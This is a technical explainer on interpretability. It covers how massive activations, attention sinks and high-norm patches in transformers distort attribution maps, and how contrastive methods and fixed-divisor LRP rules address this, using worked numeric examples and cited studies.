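# Input-invariant activations in transformer attribution maps and contrastive methods for removing them

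## Activations, attribution maps and artifacts

An attribution map is a set of scores estimating how much each piece of an input contributed to a chosen output of a neural network. The pieces are tokens (words or parts of words) in a text and small patches in an image. For example, a person can use the map to check whether a classifier that labeled a film review negative relied on the word "slow" or on something incidental.

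In transformers, the network design behind current large language models and many image models, some of the numbers computed on the way to the output are large and nearly the same for every input. These numbers carry little information about the specific input, but common scoring methods can give them much of the credit for the output. Contrastive methods try to remove that credit by subtracting a reference, which may be a second input, other tokens of the same sequence, or a second possible output.

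### From a token to a logit

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each token has a residual stream, which starts as the embedding, and every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it. The entries of this vector are its coordinates. An activation is any number the network produces for a given input, in the stream or inside a layer.

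When a model that processes text from left to right receives the review "It is very slow.", a layer begins by normalising the vector for the token "slow". LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, a simpler variant used in models such as Llama 2, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

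Attention comes next, and it is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query vector for "slow" and key vectors for "slow" and every earlier token. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head then sums the tokens' value vectors with these weights, and another matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the stream for "slow".

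The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. After another normalisation, one matrix computes a set of hidden values, a nonlinear function acts on each of them, and a second matrix maps them back to the stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_u n_u\,w_u$$

Here $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$, and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A neuron that is strongly active for every input therefore adds nearly the same vector every time. "Neuron" refers only to these hidden units, not to coordinates of the stream.

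After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final token's vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because every component adds its output to the stream, each logit is a sum of contributions from the embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs if the final normalisation is held fixed. A classifier has one logit per class instead, and an image transformer takes image patches as input instead of words.

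### Two ways to compute a map

An attribution method assigns each input feature a contribution to a chosen target, usually a single logit. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls these contributions an "attribution map" when they have the shape of the input. Heatmaps often show positive contributions in red and negative ones in blue.

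Gradient×input is the simplest method to write down. For token $i$ and target $f$,

$$R_i=\sum_k x_{i,k}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,k}}$$

where $x_{i,k}$ is coordinate $k$ of the token's embedding. The derivative measures how sensitive the target is to that coordinate, and the multiplication turns sensitivity into an estimate of how much the coordinate supplied. The same product can score any activation inside the network. It treats the network as linear around the current input, which is a rough approximation for a deep model, and the resulting maps are often noisy. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

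Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of the target and passes it backwards, one layer at a time. If a unit has the value $z_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}+b_j$ and has received relevance $R_j$, its inputs share that relevance in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit's value of 10 consists of 6 from one input, 3 from another and a bias of 1. If the unit's relevance is also 10, the inputs receive 6 and 3, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1.

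This rule aims at conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer sums to the value of the target. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the input scores sum exactly to the logit only if all biases are zero. Conservation gives the scores a common unit, so one can add them up over groups of tokens. Allouche and Keshet (2026) did so in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* for models that take images or audio along with text, and found that hallucinations often arise when the model relies less on the image or audio.

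Transformers complicate the rule because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalisation divides by a third. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), one group of methods holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed and sends relevance through the value vectors alone. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that also sends relevance through the attention weights. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half of the relevance. At the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation, which amounts to gradient×input for that step. At a normalisation layer, it treats the denominator as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. A direct linear approximation would fail there because its constant term would absorb about 99% of the relevance.

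AttnLRP does not pass a bias term's share of the relevance on to the tokens. Achtibat and colleagues treat the softmax the same way because its output is non-zero even when all its inputs are zero, as if it contained a bias. When they instead distributed that constant part over the inputs, relevance values in one example grew to about $10^{15}$, compared with a range of −4 to 4 for AttnLRP.

The drawback of AttnLRP's softmax rule is weaker conservation of relevance. In an ablation on vision transformers, *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found that the rule retained only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for fixed attention weights. AttnLRP's maps still located objects better on one of the paper's models. Some relevance also goes to positional embeddings, which encode a patch's location but not its content. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) attributes between 9% and 22% of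 total relevance to them in three sizes of the image model DeiT.

Whether AttnLRP or LRP with fixed attention weights gives the better map seems to depend on the model and the test. Arras and colleagues had models choose between a singular and a plural verb, then checked how often the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B the figure was 88% for AttnLRP, 69% for LRP with fixed attention weights, 37% for gradient×input and 24% for random scores. On GPT2-small, fixed weights did slightly better than AttnLRP (74% against 71%). *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also reports that fixed weights agreed better with the effect of removing single tokens from the input of BERT, an older text model.

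The two families treat constant activations more similarly than their formulas suggest. Arras and colleagues proved that both LRP and AttnLRP can be computed as gradient×input with modified gradients, so in both families the size of an activation is a factor in its score. Leaving out bias terms removes the constants stored as parameters, but not activations that the network recomputes for each input with the same result.

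### Constant activations, constant relevance and shared activity

An activation is input-invariant if its average over inputs is large compared with its variation between inputs. One can find such activations by running the model on many texts and recording the values, without choosing a target or an attribution method. The best-known cases are massive activations, a handful of very large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that these values stay largely constant whatever the input, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same stability for the direction of the hidden state that contains them.

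Target-invariant relevance is the part of an attribution map that stays the same when the target changes but the input does not. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) shows maps from seven methods for one image and several target classes. For most of the methods, maps for different classes were highly correlated, so a map for the wrong class looked much like a map for the right one.

Activity shared between tokens arises within a single sequence. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a caption in which a model writes "plate" and later "fork". The raw image map for "fork" also highlights regions that belong to "plate". *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) attributes this to the order of generation, because the hidden state behind each new token already contains information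 from the image, the prompt and all earlier tokens. This interference varies across inputs, since a caption without "plate" would not produce it.

An activation can be constant across inputs without its relevance being constant, and vice versa, as two activations with invented numbers show. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and the relevance score is gradient×input for the "negative" logit.

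| | Activation A | Activation B |
|---|---|---|
| Value for this review | 50 | 3 |
| Value for another review | 50 | 0 |
| Gradient of the "negative" logit | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of the "positive" logit | −0.02 | 0.5 |
| Plain score | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score after subtracting the other review's activation | 0 | 1.5 |
| Score for "negative" minus "positive" | 2 | 0 |

Activation A is the same for both reviews but pushes the two logits in opposite directions. Subtracting the second input removes it, while comparing the two outputs doubles its score. Activation B depends on the review but raises both logits equally, so comparing the two outputs removes it and subtracting the second input does not. A method that reduces one problem may therefore leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

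Published terms do not always match these distinctions. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) found that an earlier method, AttCAT, failed to mark "slow" as important in "It is very slow." They attribute this to class-irrelevant features in the activations, a wider category than constant activations. Such features could include, for example, signs that a text is about a film, which vary from text to text but need not favour either class.

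### When a score is an artifact

Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as indispensable bias terms. The model therefore depends on these constant activations, and a high attribution score on them may reflect that dependence rather than an error. Whether the score is an artifact depends on the question the map is used to answer.

The reference that an attribution method compares an input to is usually implicit. Many gradient implementations use a vector of zeros. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference, summed up as "Compared to what?", among five choices that define an attribution method. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report them along with the map.

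*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) similarly reports that people explain why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unstated. For example, the fact that Elizabeth was hot is a good explanation for why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but a poor one for why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would account for both. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes the same point with a picture of a crow, where a beak and feathers do not explain why the bird is a crow rather than a magpie.

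Many language models place a start-of-sequence token before every text. In a model that reads from left to right, nothing comes before this token, so all its activations are identical in every prompt. In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, a model answered a question about a 1922 expedition on Mount Everest, and the attribution map computed with fixed attention weights focused strongly on this token. A high score may be correct as a measure of what the logit would lose without the token's activations. It is an artifact if the map is meant to explain why the model produced this output for this text and not for another, because the token and its activations are the same in both texts. Later tokens may attend to it more in one text than in the other, but that difference originates in the later tokens.

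Some faults do not depend on the comparison an attribution makes. You et al. applied AttnLRP's equal split to the product 2 × 3 × 4. Multiplying the first two numbers first gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and no choice of reference justifies the difference. Contrastive methods do not address this kind of fault. They change the comparison in three ways.

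Contrast-CAT contrasts inputs by subtracting the activations that the model produces for a second text. Li and colleagues contrast tokens by subtracting from one token's map an estimate of what it shares with the maps of earlier tokens. A third approach contrasts outputs by using the difference between two logits as the attribution target. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) proposed this approach for language models, and Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to model errors in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*.

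## Why some activations barely change with the input

Sun and colleagues made the first systematic study of massive activations in 2024. They call a residual stream value massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. For a short sentence, at most four of the about 40,000 activations in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B are massive.

In LLaMA2-7B, the massive values occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. A text with neither a period nor a newline has only the two values at the first token. The massive values appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in coordinates 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. In Mixtral-8x7B, they also occur at delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

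Sun and colleagues recorded the values over 100 text sequences to measure how constant they are. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. By contrast, an activation at the top 1% of magnitudes in LLaMA2-7B averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which is larger than the average's magnitude.

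### Setting the values to zero or to their average

Sun and colleagues then overwrote the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They tried setting the values to zero and, separately, to their average over 100 sequences. The table gives perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) on three text collections and mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

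| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

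Setting just four of LLaMA2-7B's millions of activations to zero destroyed its ability to predict text, while zeroing four ordinary activations didn't reduce performance. Replacing the first four with their average values worked as well as keeping the originals, so the model depends on these activations being present but makes almost no use of their small changes from text to text. An attribution method that compares them with zero can therefore give them a very different score from one that compares them with their average.

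The coordinate numbers have no meaning in themselves. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared models that differed only in their random training seed. Three versions of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, had none of their three largest coordinates in common. Within one run, the largest coordinates were settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. In the paper's own 51-million-parameter model, the top three coordinates were the same for ten unrelated texts. Anyone who wants to remove these activations therefore has to locate them separately in each trained model.

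### How one layer amplifies one token

Massive activations appear abruptly. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* identifies the layer where they emerge in ten models, including layer 2 in Mistral-7B, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 6 in Llama 3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the paper's main case, they emerge at layer 7. This model has no start-of-sequence token, so its first token is an ordinary word that differs between texts. A fixed embedding therefore cannot explain why the first token's state is so constant in later layers.

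Before layer 7, the first token's vector is about as large as the others. In layer 7, the RMSNorm ahead of the feed-forward network multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The first token's values are concentrated in the coordinates with the largest scales, so its normalised vector is much larger than those of other tokens. The feed-forward network amplifies the vector further, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream. The first token's vector is then hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the rest.

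The same paper tested each component by removing it from the layer. Without the feed-forward network, large values still appeared in the middle of the model but faded in deeper layers. Without the RMSNorm, they persisted but were much smaller. The feed-forward network thus seems mainly responsible for the large values, while the normalisation controls their scale.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the feed-forward step in Llama 2 7B. In Llama and Qwen models, two matrices read the normalised input, and each neuron's activation is the product of the two results, after one of them has passed through a smooth function called SiLU. For the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Each neuron then multiplies two weighted sums of the same vector, which makes the output quadratic in the input. In a massive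 coordinate $k$ it is approximately

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the token's normalised vector, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large constant. A token whose vector extends ten times as far along $s$ gets a value a hundred times as large. The direction $s$ is nearly the same for all massive coordinates, so they become large together and in almost fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$ and stay at their normal size.

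The first token aligns with $s$ because of its position. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns its vector towards $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the items developed massive activations there. Most exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training. At later positions, vocabulary items rarely developed massive activations. Periods and newlines align with $s$ for a similar reason, because several heads in early layers make them attend mainly to themselves.

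After the amplification, a few coordinates dominate the token's vector. The next normalisation divides the vector by its overall size, which shrinks the other coordinates, and with them most of the differences between tokens, almost to zero. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors of different tokens with massive activations pointed in almost the same direction after this layer (cosine similarities close to 1). In Qwen3-4B, the amplification occurred at the same layer for common-sense questions, mathematics, logic and open-ended text, in prompts of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

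### Why later layers leave the values in place

Any later layer could in principle subtract the massive values, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that this happens only near the end of the network, where one or a few blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks between those that create the massive values and those that cancel them change these coordinates little, typically adding values two to three orders of magnitude smaller than those already there.

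Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, argue that massive activations persist because layers keep writing to their coordinates but barely read them, and so cannot correct the values there. They scored how weakly each weight matrix responds to a coordinate. A score of 0.5 is expected if the matrix treats all coordinates alike, and a score near 1 means that it hardly responds. In four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, the matrices that compute attention values scored 0.70 to 0.78 on the massive coordinates. Those that compute queries and feed-forward inputs also scored above 0.5, while the matrices that write to the stream scored 0.49 to 0.51.

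In training checkpoints, the value matrix's weak response appeared before the feed-forward amplification, which suggests that the amplification is not the first cause of the massive activations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter model in which the value matrix had to respond to every direction. The massive activations shrank but did not disappear, and other matrices became less responsive to them instead.

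Weight decay, a training rule that steadily pulls all weights towards zero, affects how large these activations become. McClendon and colleagues found that their peak size scales roughly with one over the square root of the decay strength. In the experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, training without weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.4. The size of an activation is therefore little indication of how much the model gains from it.

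### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its content. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in layer 2, and from layer 3 on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports the same order in Qwen3-4B.

The sink token's normalised vector is nearly the same for every prompt, so the key that a head computes from it is nearly the same too. In some heads, the queries of most other tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. Their dot products with ordinary keys are then mostly negative, while their dot products with the sink's key are slightly positive, so the softmax gives the sink most of the attention weight.

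An attention head's weights must sum to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, the head needs a token it can attend to with little effect. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that reacts to apostrophes. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends mostly to the start-of-sequence token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start-of-sequence token has the shortest, so the head barely changes the residual stream when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

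Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the sink's contribution somewhat differently, as a constant bias. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", they split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from the two sinks, "Summer" and the first period, and the part from all other tokens. The sinks added nearly the same vector at every position, and the pattern was very similar for other inputs. In both descriptions the contribution is constant, and it is close to zero where the sink's value vector is very short, as in the apostrophe head.

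Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep tokens distinct. Attention mixes information between tokens, and over many layers this can make their vectors too similar to be useful. In Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they removed the start-of-sequence token. Removing a token that the model relied on in training may also disturb it in other ways, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of mixing. They also predict that larger models need stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the start-of-sequence token.

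### By-product or needed device

Researchers disagree about whether transformers need massive activations or produce them only because of how they are built. Some of the evidence for the second view comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, so that the head could attend to a constant instead of a real token. This model did not develop massive activations, and it performed as well as a standard GPT-2.

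In larger tests, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads that show a strong sink.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
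| On queries and keys, and after each block | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replaced by a tanh-like function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three alternatives greatly reduced the largest activation without raising perplexity, but attention sinks remained. This contradicts the view in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that sinks are a consequence of massive activations. Standard models do seem to usually form sinks through massive activations, but a model can learn to form them another way. Sinks are not strictly necessary either. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates that let each head scale down its output depending on the current token, sinks and massive activations disappeared, with little effect on perplexity.

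Vemula (2026) argues in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* that models need massive activations. Vemula split the residual stream in two. Layers can overwrite the first stream, which serves as a workspace, but can only add to the second. By the end of training, the model computes its logits from the second stream alone. If massive activations exist only because one stream has to serve as both workspace and output, the second stream should stay free of them.

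In a model with 290 million parameters, the most prominent coordinate of the second stream was 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average over all tokens, compared with 1.01 times in a standard transformer. A stronger penalty on writing to this stream raised this ratio to 4.69. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds the feature in whichever stream it uses to produce its answer.

Two details of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The second stream receives its content from the first, and the outlier is in the same coordinate in both, so part of the effect may be copying. Normalising queries and keys in an otherwise standard model also reduced the first-token figure to 0.13, with perplexity in the same narrow range. A model can therefore, at least at this size, reach the same quality without a feature tied to the first token.

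Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose that massive activations have a function that does not depend on attention. They found these activations in small feed-forward networks with residual connections and in ResNet18, an image model without attention. They suggest that the large values move a network's internal state away from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so a small change to the input is less likely to change the output.

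In a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%. The share of predictions that survived an adversarial attack, a small input change designed to cause errors, fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect. As in the LLaMA2 experiment, this shows that a trained network depends on its largest activations, but it does not test whether a network trained to work without them would be less robust.

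A third explanation, which McClendon and colleagues credit to Chen and colleagues (2026), is that large values help during training. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so it collects gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the token's vector, so a large vector keeps the total gradient small. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time and found that gradient size and vector size changed in inverse proportion, as the explanation predicts. Removing the largest coordinate reduced the vector's size by only about 5%, so the effect depends on the whole group of large coordinates.

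Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether existing models rely on massive activations with whether all transformers must. The zeroing experiments establish that existing models do rely on them, but the 7-billion-parameter training runs are strong evidence that transformers in general do not have to.

### High-norm patches in image transformers

An image transformer has no first token as a language model does, because all patches attend to one another. It usually has a class token, an extra token whose final vector represents the whole image. In 2024 Darcet and colleagues reported that some patches, mostly in uniform areas such as plain background, develop vectors much longer than the rest. These high-norm patches draw much of the class token's attention and leave bright spots in attention maps where the image has little detail. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the model reuses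 redundant patches to store information about the whole image. To prevent this, they trained models with register tokens, extra tokens that do not come from the image and that take over this role.

High-norm patches resemble massive activations in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the image models CLIP and DINOv2, in fixed coordinates but at patches that vary from image to image. In CLIP, setting the two largest activations to zero clearly reduced accuracy, while setting them to their average did not. In versions of DINOv2 trained with registers, they replaced every register vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet classification changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in four model sizes, and they concluded that registers act as fixed biases.

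In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that high-norm patch vectors nevertheless contain information about the image. A simple classifier that received only the vector of a high-norm patch from DINOv2 reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a patch from the centre of the image and 85.6% for the class token. The two results are compatible, since a vector can contain information that the model hardly uses for classification. The term "constant" therefore applies to only a few coordinates of such a patch's vector.

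Jiang and colleagues also traced the patches to individual neurons, which they call register neurons. They found these by ranking neurons by average activation at high-norm positions. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, high-norm patches appear after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at these patches when activations were averaged over 1,000 images.

These neurons control where the high norms appear. For each register neuron, Jiang and colleagues took its highest activation in the image, copied it to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm vector then formed at the chosen position. They also added one empty token to the input and moved the activations there, which gave a trained model a register without retraining it. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. On an image segmentation benchmark, DINOv2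 improved from 48.2 to 49.1, the same score as the version trained with registers. Setting the neurons to zero without moving their activations reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%, so here too the model needs the large values somewhere.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work of Darcet and colleagues on more models. They confirmed that high-norm patches in DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, occur mainly in areas with little information. High-norm patches were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to be in these areas.

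Two other claims did not generalise. The original work linked high-norm patches to models with more than 300 million parameters, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small models such as DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. The original work also equated bright spots in attention maps with high-norm patches. This holds for DINOv2-G, but in DINOv2-L some patches received very high attention without a high norm in the final layer, so a bright spot is not enough to identify a high-norm patch. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in DINOv2's ViT-L model one layer earlier, so this mismatch may depend on which layer one measures.

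### Neurons that are active on most inputs

Register neurons respond in image after image, but only at a few patches. Other MLP neurons are active on almost any input, though the evidence about them is thinner than for massive activations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 always-active neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers were tracing circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a model's behaviour on a task, and found these 12 in the circuit for every dataset. They filtered them by hand. The paper gives no activation threshold, so the list contains neurons that an attribution method kept selecting and may not include every neuron that is constantly active.

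In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) define task-independent neurons by measuring their activations. They ran Llama 3.2-3B on 100 prompts each for question answering, summarisation and translation, and ranked the neurons in every layer by absolute activation. About 60% of the top 40% were the same for all three tasks. If the rankings were unrelated, only 16% of the top 40% would be shared, so a large group of neurons is active regardless of the task.

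This definition is much broader than the one for massive activations, covering roughly a quarter of all neurons in a layer (60% of 40%). A neuron can rank high in every task while its activation varies widely from token to token, so a high rank alone does not make it input-invariant.

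## How a constant activation comes to dominate an attribution map

Write the gradient×input score of an activation $a$ as $g\,a$, where $g$ is the derivative of the target. Let $m$ be the activation's average over many inputs and $d$ its deviation from that average on the input at hand, so that $a=m+d$. The score then splits into two parts:

$$g\,a=g\,m+g\,d$$

Only $g\,d$ reflects how the activation on this input differs from its average. The derivative $g$ multiplies both the average $m$ and the deviation $d$, so for a single activation the ratio of their contributions is $m/d$ whatever the target. When the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is one standard deviation above its average, about 95% of its score comes from $m$. For the ordinary activation that Sun, Chen and colleagues recorded for comparison, a typical deviation contributes about four times as much as the average.

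The term $g\,m$ can vary between texts because the derivative $g$ depends on the input. Suppose an activation of the start token is 100 in every text, but later tokens attend to it twice as strongly in one text as in another. If nothing else changes, $g$ also doubles, for example from 0.05 to 0.10, and $g\,m$ rises from 5 to 10. This part of the score can therefore contain information about the text.

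### Why the zero reference matters

Gradient×input is a linear estimate of how much the target would fall if the activation went from its actual value to zero. With another reference $r$, the estimate becomes

$$g\,(a-r)=g\,(m-r)+g\,d$$

The average contributes fully to the attribution when $r=0$ and not at all when $r=m$. These two choices of $r$ make very different comparisons for massive activations, because setting those activations to zero destroys a model's predictions, while setting them to their average hardly changes the predictions.

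The zero point of an activation is partly an arbitrary result of how the network stores its numbers. A network could store the start token's activation as its difference from 100 and add the 100 back through a bias wherever it uses the value. Every output and every derivative would stay the same, but the activation's gradient×input score would fall from 5 to 0. This violates a requirement listed in *Robust Explainability*, that a constant shift of the input should not change the attribution if it makes no difference to the network. The tutorial gives zero, a random number and the average over a dataset as possible references. It also describes DeepLIFT, an older method that compares each neuron's activation with its value on a baseline input.

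### A three-token example

A small linear model shows how much a constant activation can take. Its "negative" logit for a film review is a sum over tokens:

$$\text{logit}=\sum_i\left(0.05\,C_i+1.0\,S_i\right)$$

The activation $C$ is very large at the start token of every review, and the activation $S$ responds to words of disapproval. The numbers are invented.

| Token | $C$ | $S$ | Score from $C$ | Score from $S$ | Total | Share |
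|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100 | 0 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 69% |
| "film" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2% |
| "slow" | 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.05 | 28% |

The logit is 20 times as sensitive to $S$ as to $C$, but $C$ is so large at the start token that it still contributes most of the total. The arithmetic is correct, since the scores add up to the logit of 7.20 and setting $C$ to zero at the start token would lower the logit by 5.00.

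The map still explains this review poorly. If the third token were "great", with $S=-2$, the start token would again score 5.00 and look like strong evidence that a favourable review is negative. Many heatmaps also scale their colours to the highest score, so "slow" would appear at 41% of full intensity. If the three scores were measured from the average of $C$ at each position, they would be 0, 0.10 and 2.00.

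### What normalisation does to the score

The example leaves out normalisation. Because RMSNorm divides a token's vector by its root mean square, multiplying the vector by ten does not change the result. Suppose a target $f$ depends on a vector $x$ only through RMSNorm. Apart from the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $f(cx)=f(x)$ for every positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

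$$\sum_k x_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}=0$$

The left side is the token's score, which is gradient×input summed over the vector's components. It is zero no matter how strongly the target depends on the vector's direction.

LRP rules for transformers avoid this by treating the divisor as a fixed number. The normalisation is then linear, and the vector's full contribution passes through it. For the vector (7, 1), the root mean square is 5 and the normalised vector is (1.4, 0.2). The table compares the scores of the two coordinates.

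| Target | Value | Plain gradient×input | Divisor fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First normalised coordinate | 1.4 | 0.028 and −0.028 | 1.4 and 0 |
| Second normalised coordinate | 0.2 | −0.196 and 0.196 | 0 and 0.2 |

In the first row, the large coordinate gets almost no credit for a value that comes entirely from it, because increasing it also increases the divisor. In the second row, it gets a negative score for a target that it affects only through the divisor.

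LayerNorm behaves the same way. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, proved that gradient×input through LayerNorm approaches zero as the small constant in LayerNorm's divisor approaches zero. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derived the gradient, which has almost no component along the input's direction and is inversely proportional to the input's length. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) found a similar inverse relation for RMSNorm.

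A token whose vector is 1,000 times as long therefore has derivatives about 1,000 times smaller. When a method holds the normalisation divisor constant and multiplies the vector by its derivatives, these factors cancel, so the score depends on the normalised vector and on what later layers do with it. A massive activation dominates such a map because it makes the token's normalised vector nearly the same in every text and because many other tokens attend to that vector, not because of its raw size.

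The zero-sum result is exact only if the vector has no other route to the target. This is true of the final token's vector just before the last normalisation, and of the start token's vector just before the last attention layer. Earlier in the network, the residual stream also carries the vector forward without normalising it, so the vector's length affects how much weight later additions have. For a token with massive activations, the middle layers add very little relative to its vector, so the scores should still nearly cancel along routes through those layers, but they may not for ordinary tokens.

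Integrated gradients with a zero baseline has a related problem. The straight path from zero to $x$ changes only the vector's length, so a target that depends on $x$ through RMSNorm stays constant along almost the whole path. All of the change happens very close to zero, where 50 evenly spaced steps can easily miss it. Mehri and colleagues proved that this numerical instability is unavoidable with a fixed number of steps. Across seven image transformers, the scores from integrated gradients differed from the output by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for gradient×input.

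Plain gradient×input therefore suppresses much of a constant vector's score, but it suppresses the scores of informative vectors in the same way. Holding the divisor fixed restores both.

### LibraGrad and the methods that followed

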